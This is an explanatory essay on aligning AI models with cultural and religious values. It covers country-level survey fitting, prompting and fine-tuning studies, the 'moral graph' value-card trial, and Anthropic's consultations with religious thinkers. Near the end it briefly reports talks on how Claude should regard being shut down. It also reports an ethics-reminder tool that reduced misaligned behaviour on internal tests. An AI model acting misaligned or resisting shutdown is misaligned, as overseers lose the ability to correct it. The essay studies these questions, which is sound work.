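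Machine translation may account for some of the differences between languages, and the scoring was rough. Two people who scored a sample of 100 replies agreed exactly on only 56 per cent, though they were within one point of each other on 95 per cent. Accepting a restriction also isn't always a mistake, since governments may lawfully limit many rights in an emergency. But the scenarios were the same in every language, and nobody had told the models to apply local norms. If newer models behave the same way, the dying woman's right to know could depend on the language her son types in, and neither of them could appeal to a court.

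## Fitting models to each country's survey answers

A company could find out what people already think and build its system to match, rather than look for principles that every tradition could accept. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He saw his job as making sure that it accurately reflects the preferences of its users for now, and eventually those of humanity. A year earlier he had suggested using AI to poll billions of people about their values, as Confino reported in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (2024).

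Altman was speaking off the cuff, and elsewhere in the interview he described a different approach, in which OpenAI writes rules for its models after consulting hundreds of moral philosophers, and he or the board can override any of those rules. Carlson asked whether he would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Altman answered that people should be free to hold such a view without the AI telling them they are wrong, rather than appealing to the average.

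Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that scholars and believers object that traditions often contradict one another. If half of humanity thinks an act is a duty and the other half thinks it is a sin, nobody holds the average view. A more careful plan would be to match models to one country at a time, so that Jordanians get answers close to those Jordanians give. Researchers have tried this by naming the country in the prompt and by training models on survey data, and have mostly checked the results against the World Values Survey.

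### Measuring the distance from a country's answers

Suppose a survey asks people how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In one country, half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. If a model answering for that country gives 3 as its answer every time, its average exactly matches the country's, even though nobody there chose 3.

For this reason many researchers compare all the answers and not just the averages. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match people's answers. For a scale with n options,

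W = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₙ₋₁ − Gₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1),

where Fₖ is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and Gₖ is the same share for the model. Dividing by n − 1 makes the largest possible distance 1. In the divorce example, F is 0.5 at each of the first four options, while G is 0, 0, 1 and 1. So

W = (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5.

The model would also score 0.5 if it always answered 1 or always answered 5. No single answer can do better in a country this divided. To score 0, the model would have to answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

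Other studies place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which two political scientists developed from the World Values Survey. It reduces ten questions to two coordinates. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. The distance between a model at (x, y) and a country at (a, b) is the length of the straight line between them:

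d = √((x − a)² + (y − b)²).

Because the map uses national averages, it would not show the problem in the divorce example. A model could have exactly the same position on the map as a country while giving answers that hardly anyone there would give.

### Naming the country in the prompt

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the map's ten questions. They told each model to answer first as an average human being, and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's on the map and 4.10 from Jordan's.

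Naming the country brought the models' answers closer to that country's survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so GPT-4o matched Finnish answers better when answering as an average human being than when answering as a Finn. It may have exaggerated the traits that its training data describes as distinctively Finnish, though Tao and colleagues did not test this.

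Later models show a similar pattern. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different survey and found that most of eight models, including GPT-5, were closest to the United States by default. Seven of the eight moved towards a country when the prompt named it, but they had trouble with Japan and China. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using software to search for better prompts improved the average result but still failed for some countries.

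How the prompt mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. One prompt gave only the question in the local language. The others added that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how it thought someone from there would answer. The researchers then calculated

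gain = d(plain English answer, people's answers) − d(answer to the prompt, people's answers),

which is positive if the prompt brought the model closer to the people of that country. They mostly used the Wasserstein distance for d.

| | Local language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
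| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the larger gains are modest. When GPT-5.4 predicted people's answers, its distance from them fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But the study recorded only one answer for each combination of model, prompt, question and group, and compared it with the answers of a whole population. As in the divorce example, one answer cannot match people who disagree, so no prompt could have reduced the distance to zero.

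Gains were largest on religion. The models did much worse on trust in institutions, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Britain, Canada and the United States were hard for every model, perhaps because the models' default answers were already fairly close and only small corrections would have helped. When Jais, a small model built for Arabic speakers, was asked to predict the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, its answers moved further from theirs.

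Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. A pollster might ask that way, but the man with the widowed mother would be more likely to mention where he is from and ask what to do. Mentioning the country had much less effect on most of the models. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a man who says he is from China has not asked to hear what most Chinese people think. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt to him.

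### Training models on survey answers

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ziaei (2026) did this in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, using World Values Survey data from twelve countries. Each example paired a roughly 60-word description of a real respondent with that person's answer to a question. The most accurate model, a version of the openly available Tulu 3, trained on 15 questions and then predicted answers to six others. Fine-tuning raised the share of those answers it got exactly right from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent.

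Always giving the most common answer overall to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time. Giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, which is more accurate than the trained model, but this requires knowing the test results in advance.

Ziaei also divided the standard deviation of the predictions by the standard deviation of people's real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the two vary equally. Training lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five Western countries but was only 0.11 for Nigeria, where the model gave nearly everyone the same answers. Nigerians are about half Muslim and half Christian, so a single Nigerian view would not belong to either tradition.

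A model that always predicts the most likely answer will vary less than people do, because two people who fit the same description may disagree. Ziaei estimates that even an ideal predictor working from these descriptions would have a ratio of about 0.31, so the overall ratio of 0.50 is less alarming than it looks. But the ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below 0.31, which suggests that the model failed to reflect differences between people that the descriptions did mention.

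One test question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The trained model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where interviewers had asked this question. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The prediction was wrong about what Kenyans said, but nobody should want a chatbot to base its advice to Kenyan husbands on the true figure. A company that matches its system to each country's answers would need principles for deciding which answers to leave out, and it would be back to looking for a moral minimum that people everywhere could accept.

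Training on one population can also make a model worse at representing another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, and to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their lives. A Polish model, Bielik, did worst with five groups of Americans. When answering as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 about 90 per cent of the time, while 37 per cent of the real men had chosen 10.

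The researchers trained Bielik on the five groups' most common answers to 236 questions that had nothing to do with religion. Its distance from those groups on the question about God then fell by 16.8 per cent. But its distance from Chinese groups rose by 50.2 per cent on average, because it now portrayed Chinese people as more religious too. The five groups it represented worst had all been American, but after the training they were all older Chinese people. When the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Chinese groups, it moved further from most of those groups and closer to Americans.

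The study is small, with three countries and a single test question. Still, Bielik seems to have learned to give higher numbers without learning anything about what God means to Americans.

### What a preference leaves out

Better training might fix these faults, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection that would apply even if a model matched every survey perfectly. Preferences leave out people's reasons, so they cannot show what a moral disagreement is about. Suppose one group ranks free speech above the removal of harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round. The first group may believe that open debate is how people find the truth, and the second that some speech destroys the dignity of those it attacks. They could argue about this, and one might persuade the other. A record of their preferences would show only the opposite rankings,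 which makes the disagreement look like a difference of taste, such as preferring tea to coffee.

The loss also matters when people agree. Imagine two communities where 70 per cent of people reject the sale of organs and 30 per cent accept it, so a survey about organ sales would give the same result in both. In the first, those who object think that payment tempts the poor to harm themselves and that organs should only be given as gifts. In the second, they believe that the body must be buried whole.

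If someone then asks about unpaid donation, almost everyone in the first community may approve, since no one is being paid. In the second, the same 70 per cent will object. A model fitted only to the answers about sales has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts that 70 per cent will object, it is right about the second community and wrong by about 70 points about the first. If it predicts 35 per cent, it is wrong by about 35 points for each.

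The reasons would also help with less obvious cases. Suppose the government offers to pay for donors' funerals. People in the first community would have to decide whether this is a payment for the organ or a way of saying thank you, and they might well disagree. In the second community the offer would make no difference. A table of percentages wouldn't show this, so it fails the new-case test here, although both communities would accept it as a correct record of their answers.

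A real language model might do better because its training text also describes the communities. If that text covered the second community's burial customs, the model could work out what people there would say about donation. But its success would come from the reasons in that text, which fitting it to the percentages would not have taught it.

Edelman and colleagues add that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts a career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same. Some economists try to correct for this by leaving out choices people made in ignorance or under the influence of an addiction. But they then have to decide what counts as being well informed, which they can't determine from preferences. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which keep the reasons for a choice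 and its social setting.

### The case for using preferences

Defenders of preferences can reply that a survey respects people's own verdicts. A shepherd's answer counts as much as a theologian's, and neither has to justify it. Once researchers start collecting reasons, educated and articulate people are likely to have more influence. Whoever writes the reasons down may also get them wrong, a risk that reporting only percentages avoids. For example, when Lee and colleagues explained Confucian duties as a kind of contract, they attributed to Confucians a reason that many would reject.

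Respecting a verdict is harder than recording it, though. In the first community, 70 per cent rejected a market in organs. If a chatbot took this as a sign of general unease about transplants and discouraged them from donating, it would be using their verdict to oppose something they approve of. The majority's verdict is also little help to the other 30 per cent, who may be asking the chatbot for advice because they disagree with their neighbours.

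A second apparent advantage of preferences is that researchers can record how people rank options without deciding what morality is or which tradition is right. Edelman and colleagues answer that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so researchers need some idea of what people value to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, researchers might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure. They would already have to understand integrity to see that these questions reveal it.

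Enough questions can reveal a pattern. If the survey had asked about donation as well as sales, the two communities would have looked quite different, and a careful reader could have guessed why. But a researcher who thinks to add that question already suspects that some people object to the money and others to the use of the body. The survey will also always leave out other cases, such as the paid funeral.

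The best argument for preferences is that anyone can check them. Ziaei could show that a model had portrayed Nigerians as nearly identical because the World Values Survey had interviewed Nigerians and published their answers. A written account of what Nigerians believe and why is much harder to check, since informed readers may disagree about whether it is fair. Survey answers can help test such an account. If an essay implies that a community's members welcome organ donation, but 70 per cent of them say they reject it, the author has to explain the discrepancy. This is a good reason to keep collecting preferences as evidence about a tradition, but it does not make reproducing them a sufficient goal for an AI system.

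### Where societies stand and how they have changed

Newer models are fairly good at estimating a society's current values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They asked each model what share of the population would choose each answer, and used the results to place the country on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Their map uses a different scale from Tao and colleagues', so the distances are not comparable. On it, the average country is 0.40 from the centre. When the prompt named the country, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 from its latest surveyed position, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country.

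The models were much worse at describing change. The survey position that best matched their description of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. For four countries that had barely moved, the models showed more movement than the surveys did.

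Most societies on the map have drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could appear accurate just by moving every country that way. To check for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's predicted changes from one survey to the next. If a model captured when a country changed, its predictions should match the real changes better in their original order than in a random one. Only Gemini passed this check in every version of the analysis. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had clearly reversed direction at some point. Together, the four models reproduced four of a possible 24 reversals.

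These failures might only mean that the models lacked data. There is probably far less text about what ordinary Zimbabweans thought in 2001 than about what they think now, and a model may blend descriptions from different years. A forecaster unsure how far a country has moved will also tend to predict too little change. More data does seem to help. Ziaei cites a study in which Kim and Lee trained a model on a long-running American survey. The model then predicted individuals' opinions well for years when interviewers had not asked the question, but less well for questions that interviewers had never asked.

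Daryani and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data explains everything. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately, and most of them have plenty of text online in their own languages. But this evidence concerns where the countries stand now, not how they changed. The team adds that a model may contain information about the past that it does not use when a prompt merely mentions a year.

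A model's failure to track changes in a country's survey answers is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the country's morals. A Japanese grandmother may understand her country's morals very well and have no idea how its average answers moved between 2000 and 2019, while a database could supply all those averages without understanding anything. Even a complete series of surveys would not show whether people had good reasons for changing their views, which Edelman and colleagues consider the most important thing about moral change. If a society came to reject slavery, for example, a record of its preferences would show only that its ranking had changed.

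A better test would have models predict a change in values from its causes. After the economic collapse of the early 1990s, several former Soviet republics moved back towards traditional and survival values. Researchers could describe a similar collapse in an invented country, so that models had no survey figures to remember, and ask which way people's answers would move and why. A model that understood why people might turn to family and church when their wages and pensions disappear should predict the right direction. People who had lived through such a collapse could also correct its explanation.

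## Recording values together with their reasons

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues proposed thick models of value to record the reasons that surveys leave out, in a form that both people and machines can use. The name recalls both thick concepts and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which reports an action together with its meaning for the people involved and so distinguishes a wink from a twitch.

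Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a model of value. It should separate what people care about from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure, so that an app doesn't treat hours of scrolling as evidence that the user values company. It should represent what people value together, such as trust within a town. It should also include enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in a situation nobody asked about, which is also the purpose of the new-case test.

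### A grammar for values

Edelman and colleagues call written principles, such as AI companies' constitutions and model specifications, "values-as-text", and think they have too little structure. Suppose a model has a rule to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the ideas helps somewhat with both. The rule doesn't specify which kind of help counts, so the model relies on patterns from its training. If the developers then add "but be safe", they can't easily predict how the model will combine the two rules.

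Loose text also allows entries that are not values. When researchers invite the public to contribute, some people submit slogans such as "Family Values". Two people may support the slogan but mean different things by it, or support it only to show which side they are on. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from this criticism because lawyers have precedents and agreed procedures for interpreting its text. A company that explained its rules and kept a public record of how it applied them would presumably escape much of the criticism too.

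Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model of values to a grammar. English grammar rules out "kindness the very" but accepts both "God exists" and "God does not exist". A thick model would likewise restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. It might accept only considerations of a certain kind, or only norms that some community practises. It might check whether a consideration stays useful from several points of view, or require each new value to improve on an earlier one. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

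### How the moral graph worked

Their main example is a process that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman built around GPT-4 with support from OpenAI and described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The paper draws on a 1977 essay by Taylor on human agency to define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want one that is open and one that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because intimacy is part of what the person cherishes in the friendship, while being open is merely useful.

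People usually answer questions about their values with rules and slogans, so the chatbot interviewer asked what they paid attention to when making a certain kind of choice. If they couldn't answer, it asked about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. It then wrote a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list on a card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest". If an earlier participant's card seemed to express the same value, the system offered that one instead.

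To find out how the cards related to each other, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and asked whether the person had become wiser. They counted one value as wiser than another in a given situation if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value may clarify what the other was really about, or balance it against something else that matters. In one story, a person who has always relied on discipline gets absorbed in astronomy after a chat with a friend and concludes that curiosity is a happier route to achievement. If most participants who read a story agreed that the person had become wiser, the system drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the situation. The cards and arrows made up the moral graph.

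The researchers picked the leading cards with PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that itself ranks highly. In a simplified form,

score(v) = 1 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / L(u),

where the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. Then B scores 1, A scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57. A and D have one arrow each, so counting arrows would produce a tie. PageRank puts D first because it improves on a card that was already an improvement.

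### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, and the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median session took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

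The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt that the process represented them well. Each also saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their card's position was fair. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a first report on the trial from the researchers' own organisation, states that the researchers dropped only 2 of 71 possible arrows because participants disagreed about the direction.

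This much agreement is impressive given that one of the questions is about abortion, but the stories may have helped to produce it. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Xunzi, an early Confucian who thought that people become good through long training, could have reversed the astronomy story, so that a pupil drifts from one enthusiasm to the next until steady practice gives her something worth being curious about. To test this fairly, researchers could show the reversed story to other participants and see how many approve. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such comparison, though they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

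The chatbot interviewer may also have influenced people. In the trial, 71 per cent of participants said that the process had clarified their thinking, but they might have said the same if the chatbot had changed their minds. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that even short conversations can do this.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards applied beyond the question that had prompted them. Participants shown a mixture of cards selected 38.2 per cent of those written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. This could mean that the cards generalise well, as the researchers believe, or that many are vague. A card that suits an abortion, unfinished homework and a riot equally well may be as vague as the moral that justice ultimately prevails. The system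 had also picked cards that resembled each participant's own, which would make them seem relevant whatever the question.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger trial with 100 questions and participants from around the world. It hoped to find more agreement than surveys do, because people answering the World Values Survey say whether we depend too much on science and too little on faith, but not why. No trial outside the United States seems to have followed. The institute next listed a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its projects. Its *WiseLLama-8B*, a small English-language model from 2024, was trained on artificial conversations in which a language model had identified what to attend to. The model marks the values behind each part of its answers, which makes the answers easier to check, but those values did not come from interviews. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues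 still listed as an open question whether the method could work for larger and more diverse populations.

### Two cards for welcoming a stranger

Suppose a Benedictine monk and a Pashtun villager each tell the chatbot how they receive a stranger. The monk follows a sixth-century rule that tells monks to receive every guest as Christ. The villager follows Pashtunwali, the traditional code of the Pashtuns of Afghanistan and Pakistan, which includes a duty to welcome and protect guests. Their cards might look like this:

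| | The monk's card | The villager's card |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Receiving Christ in the Guest | Honouring the Guest |
| Summary | Welcome whoever comes as Christ. | Feed, shelter and protect whoever comes, and ask for nothing back. |
| What to attend to | SIGNS that the guest is poor or has come a long way | NEEDS that the guest is too polite to mention |
| | CHANCES to serve the guest with one's own hands | DANGERS that may have followed the guest to the door |
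| | MOMENTS to pray together | OFFERS of payment that would turn the welcome into a sale |

A survey would probably record only that both men think hospitality is very important, but the cards show how they might act differently. If the guest leaves money on the table, the villager should hand it back, while nothing on the monk's card rules out a gift to the monastery. If armed men come looking for the guest, the villager has to protect him, but the monk's card has nothing about danger. A Benedictine who thought a monastery should also protect the guest could point out the omission. The cards therefore do fairly well on the new-case test.

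They also leave out things that either man might put first. The monk believes Christ told his followers that whatever they did for a stranger they did for him, and he expects to be judged on it. He treats guests as Christ for that reason, not because he finds it a meaningful way to live. On the card, this belief about the world becomes something to bear in mind. For the villager, hospitality concerns his household's honour, which depends partly on what the neighbours see. An interviewer might leave this out because a concern for reputation looks instrumental, or like the social pressure that Edelman and colleagues want to filter out. But for many Pashtuns, honour is a large part of what makes hospitality worth practising.

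Obligations that last over time are another difficulty. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied societies in which a gift creates a duty to give something back later. Giving something back immediately would turn the gift into a transaction, and much of its social meaning lies in the delay. The villager's card warns against immediate payment, but a card lists what one person attends to when making a choice, so it has no obvious place for an obligation that may connect two families for years.

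Ranking the two cards would lose more. To write a story about a change of values, GPT-4 first had to name a meaningful thing that both values were really about. Taylor's language of contrast also starts from something common to two ways of life, but it then presents them as alternative answers, whereas the moral graph is used to find the wiser one. The winner might be a third participant's card, called something like "Making Strangers Feel Safe", that mentions neither Christ nor honour. Ties are possible, because the system draws no arrow when participants disagree about its direction.

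### Wisdom as a new dominant vocabulary

In the American trial, a Christian woman wrote in response to the abortion question that the girl "would be committing murder". When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she recalled that in college she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said she had since matured in her faith. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

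She accepted this for Christians only. She explained that Jesus is the only way to God, so encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was about her personal values and that it would respect other users' beliefs in the same way. She refused again, then finally agreed "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the paper does not include her condition.

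The woman believes that her religion is true, but the card records only that she is loyal to it, and a Muslim could hold the same card. By her own account, the card fails the recognition test. The winning card in this part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses conscience and a person's own relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues welcome the change as a further reduction in ideology. Many Christians would also prefer the winning card, but others would see the change as replacing one theology with another.

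Klingefjord and colleagues add that in 89 per cent of cases, people whose card had lost endorsed the winning card over their own. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the question as whether a participant's card had ended up in a fair position, and people can accept that they lost a fair vote without thinking the winners wiser.

In another example, from the institute's first report, someone suggests that the girl should talk to a local religious leader. The chatbot looks for the reason behind this rule, which may be that she should have wise mentors. A sensible aunt with no religion would make a good mentor, but people who think a priest's authority comes from ordination would not accept her as a substitute for one. The institute holds that religious rules often exist to protect such underlying values, a view similar to the Marxist claim that the Reformation was really about class.

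The idea of a wiser value has a similar bias. By this definition, people who learn to do without an earlier value have grown, but in a tradition that judges a life by its faithfulness to a revelation, they may have lost their way. On the abortion question, a card called "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top as more judgements came in. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success, because it was the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion, and the process had found their expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. But the card came from only about 13 of 60 such conversations (22 per cent), and its title could summarise modern liberalism. A process that favoured liberal values would have given the same result. The cards do well on the reverse test, since autonomy and obedience appear in the same format, but the ranking does worse because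 it presents autonomy as what people choose when they become wiser.

Schmer-Galunder objects more generally that values emerge through social practice and are not properties that a researcher can extract. *Culture in the Code* proposes moving towards "thick alignment", a term it credits to Alondra Nelson, which would involve attending to how values arise and giving the affected communities more authority to interpret them. Anthropologists learn how values arise by living with people for one to three years. Geertz found, for example, that Balinese men bet large parts of their income on cockfights they seemed likely to lose. They bet to show allegiance and save face, which a record of the bets would not reveal.

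This criticism applies better to data about behaviour than to the moral graph, since the chatbot does ask people for their reasons. The claim that values cannot be extracted also seems too strong, because Geertz's essay on the cockfight is a written record too, and Schmer-Galunder writes that thick description extracts and preserves values. A 15-minute interview with one person reveals far less about values than a year of fieldwork in a village, which is a more convincing criticism. Schmer-Galunder admits that fieldwork is impractical for AI, and that anthropologists long imposed outside categories on colonised peoples.

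Schmer-Galunder also doubts that values make good targets for training, because more of a value is not always better. A courageous person does not take every possible risk, and a host who took every chance to serve a guest would be exhausting. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to limit this problem by tying each value to a situation, so it guides only part of a conversation. They concede that a model could still take the value too far within that part.

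### The case for stating a theory

Every method of aligning AI with values relies on some idea of what values are, and defenders of the moral graph can say that their idea is at least open to criticism. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that most researchers leave theirs unstated. Of 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. In 91 per cent, the researchers did not say which group's values they meant.

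The figure for preferences is partly due to the method, because Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, mostly about preference training, and collected later work that cited them. They also classed 66 per cent of the papers' accounts of value as thin and 3 per cent as thick, but pairs of raters agreed on this only 52.8 per cent of the time. Their main point, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that researchers who train a model on preferences without defining values still assume a lot about values, for example that they belong to individuals, stay fixed and fit on a single scale.

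Edelman and colleagues would reply to the charge that they are creating a new dominant vocabulary by saying that their grammar fixes only the form of a value, not its content. But grammars also affect what people mention. A Korean speaker has to choose verb endings that reflect the relationship with the listener. An English translation usually leaves this out, although English speakers can express the same respect with extra effort. Value cards similarly make it easy to record what a person notices and feels, but awkward to record who commanded an act or who owes it to whom. If a value has to be something a person finds meaningful in choosing, the interviewer has to rewrite "God forbids it" before it counts.

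A better reply for Edelman and colleagues is that value cards are only one possible format. A model that tied norms to the communities that practise them could include the villager's honour without treating it as social pressure. But they also want thick models to give AI systems, companies and governments a common language, and using separate formats for separate traditions would make that harder.

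Researchers could test how much the card format matters by letting participants change it. Pashtun elders might add a line stating who owes the duty, and Benedictines might ask which of two cards is more faithful instead of which is wiser. Americans could then use the altered cards to describe their own customs, and might find that they too feel obliged to return a dinner invitation, though not immediately.

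## Anthropic's consultations with religious traditions

AI companies can also consult people from different traditions in person. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, seems to have done this more than its competitors. Its co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025, according to The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

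In late March 2026, about 15 Christians from churches, universities and business spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters. Four of them described the meeting to The Washington Post for *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). Anthropic's staff asked how to guide Claude's moral and spiritual development, and how Claude should answer people who are grieving or might harm themselves. The group also discussed how Claude should regard being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God".

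Anthropic met with Jews, Hindus, Mormons, Sikhs and Greek Orthodox Christians in late April, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists with philosophical interests, counts more than a dozen such meetings. Ramesh (2026) reported in October that they included a Hindu monk, in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*.

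*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 19 May 2026) reports talks with clergy and thinkers from over 15 unnamed religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped the talks would inform which behaviours it tests and what it writes in Claude's constitution, a document of about 29,000 words that describes how Claude should think and behave. It did not want to align Claude with any one tradition. According to the company, one of the constitution's principles is that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor".

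This aim is more demanding than Altman's "weighted average", because presenting a tradition in depth requires giving its reasons. It also lists secular views alongside religious ones, as the reverse test would require. But it leaves open whose terms Claude should use. Claude could explain Confucian and Christian ethics equally thoroughly as two theories of personal wellbeing, which would satisfy neither Confucians nor Christians.

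### What participants thought

Most of the participants who have spoken publicly were favourable. All four who talked to The Washington Post believed that Anthropic sincerely wanted outside views to improve its AI. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, said that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cares about religious ethics. Fauria (2026) writes in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, an Associated Press report, that Anthropic's rigour impressed Sullivan compared with other technology companies she had met. She likened Anthropic to a good college campus full of curious people.

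Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American there was reason to believe Anthropic was sincere, because religious thinkers would soon notice a pretence and the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. He thought the staff had blind spots but had invited outsiders for that reason.

Jenna Nicholas, an investor and a Bahá'í, describes an April gathering in *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (Religion News Service, 2026). She heard a view shared by the Bahá'í, Confucian, Christian and Sikh traditions, that people are made for community and suffer when they are cut off from it. The group discussed how to train Claude to reduce loneliness. It is useful to ask religious people about this because a company that earns money from conversations may be reluctant to encourage its users to turn to their neighbours instead.

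These accounts are good evidence that the staff listened, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic did next, because the participants saw the meetings and not the training that followed. Green recalled people at his meeting wondering what to do with the information they now had. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggested to Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge what such companies do, and the incentives they face, than to work out whether their executives are sincere. Outsiders can't easily judge Anthropic's actions here, since many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research.

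Some of the best-documented changes of mind were among the participants. According to The New York Times, Anthropic also used the talks to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. The reporter interviewed 20 of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved. Many said they had arrived sceptical, many left ready to take the idea seriously, and at least a few came away convinced. Gadamer argued that understanding changes both sides of an encounter, so one would also want to know what changed at Anthropic.

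### A reminder of the model's own commitments

Anthropic reports one technical result, which grew out of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Participants kept returning to the part other people play in moral development. A mentor can serve as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. The researchers wondered whether something similar might help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments.

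Claude tended to use the tool just before doing something consequential, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became much less common on several internal tests. Anthropic gave no figures and had not yet worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from stopping to think. Comparing the tool with one that returns an empty message would help to separate the two.

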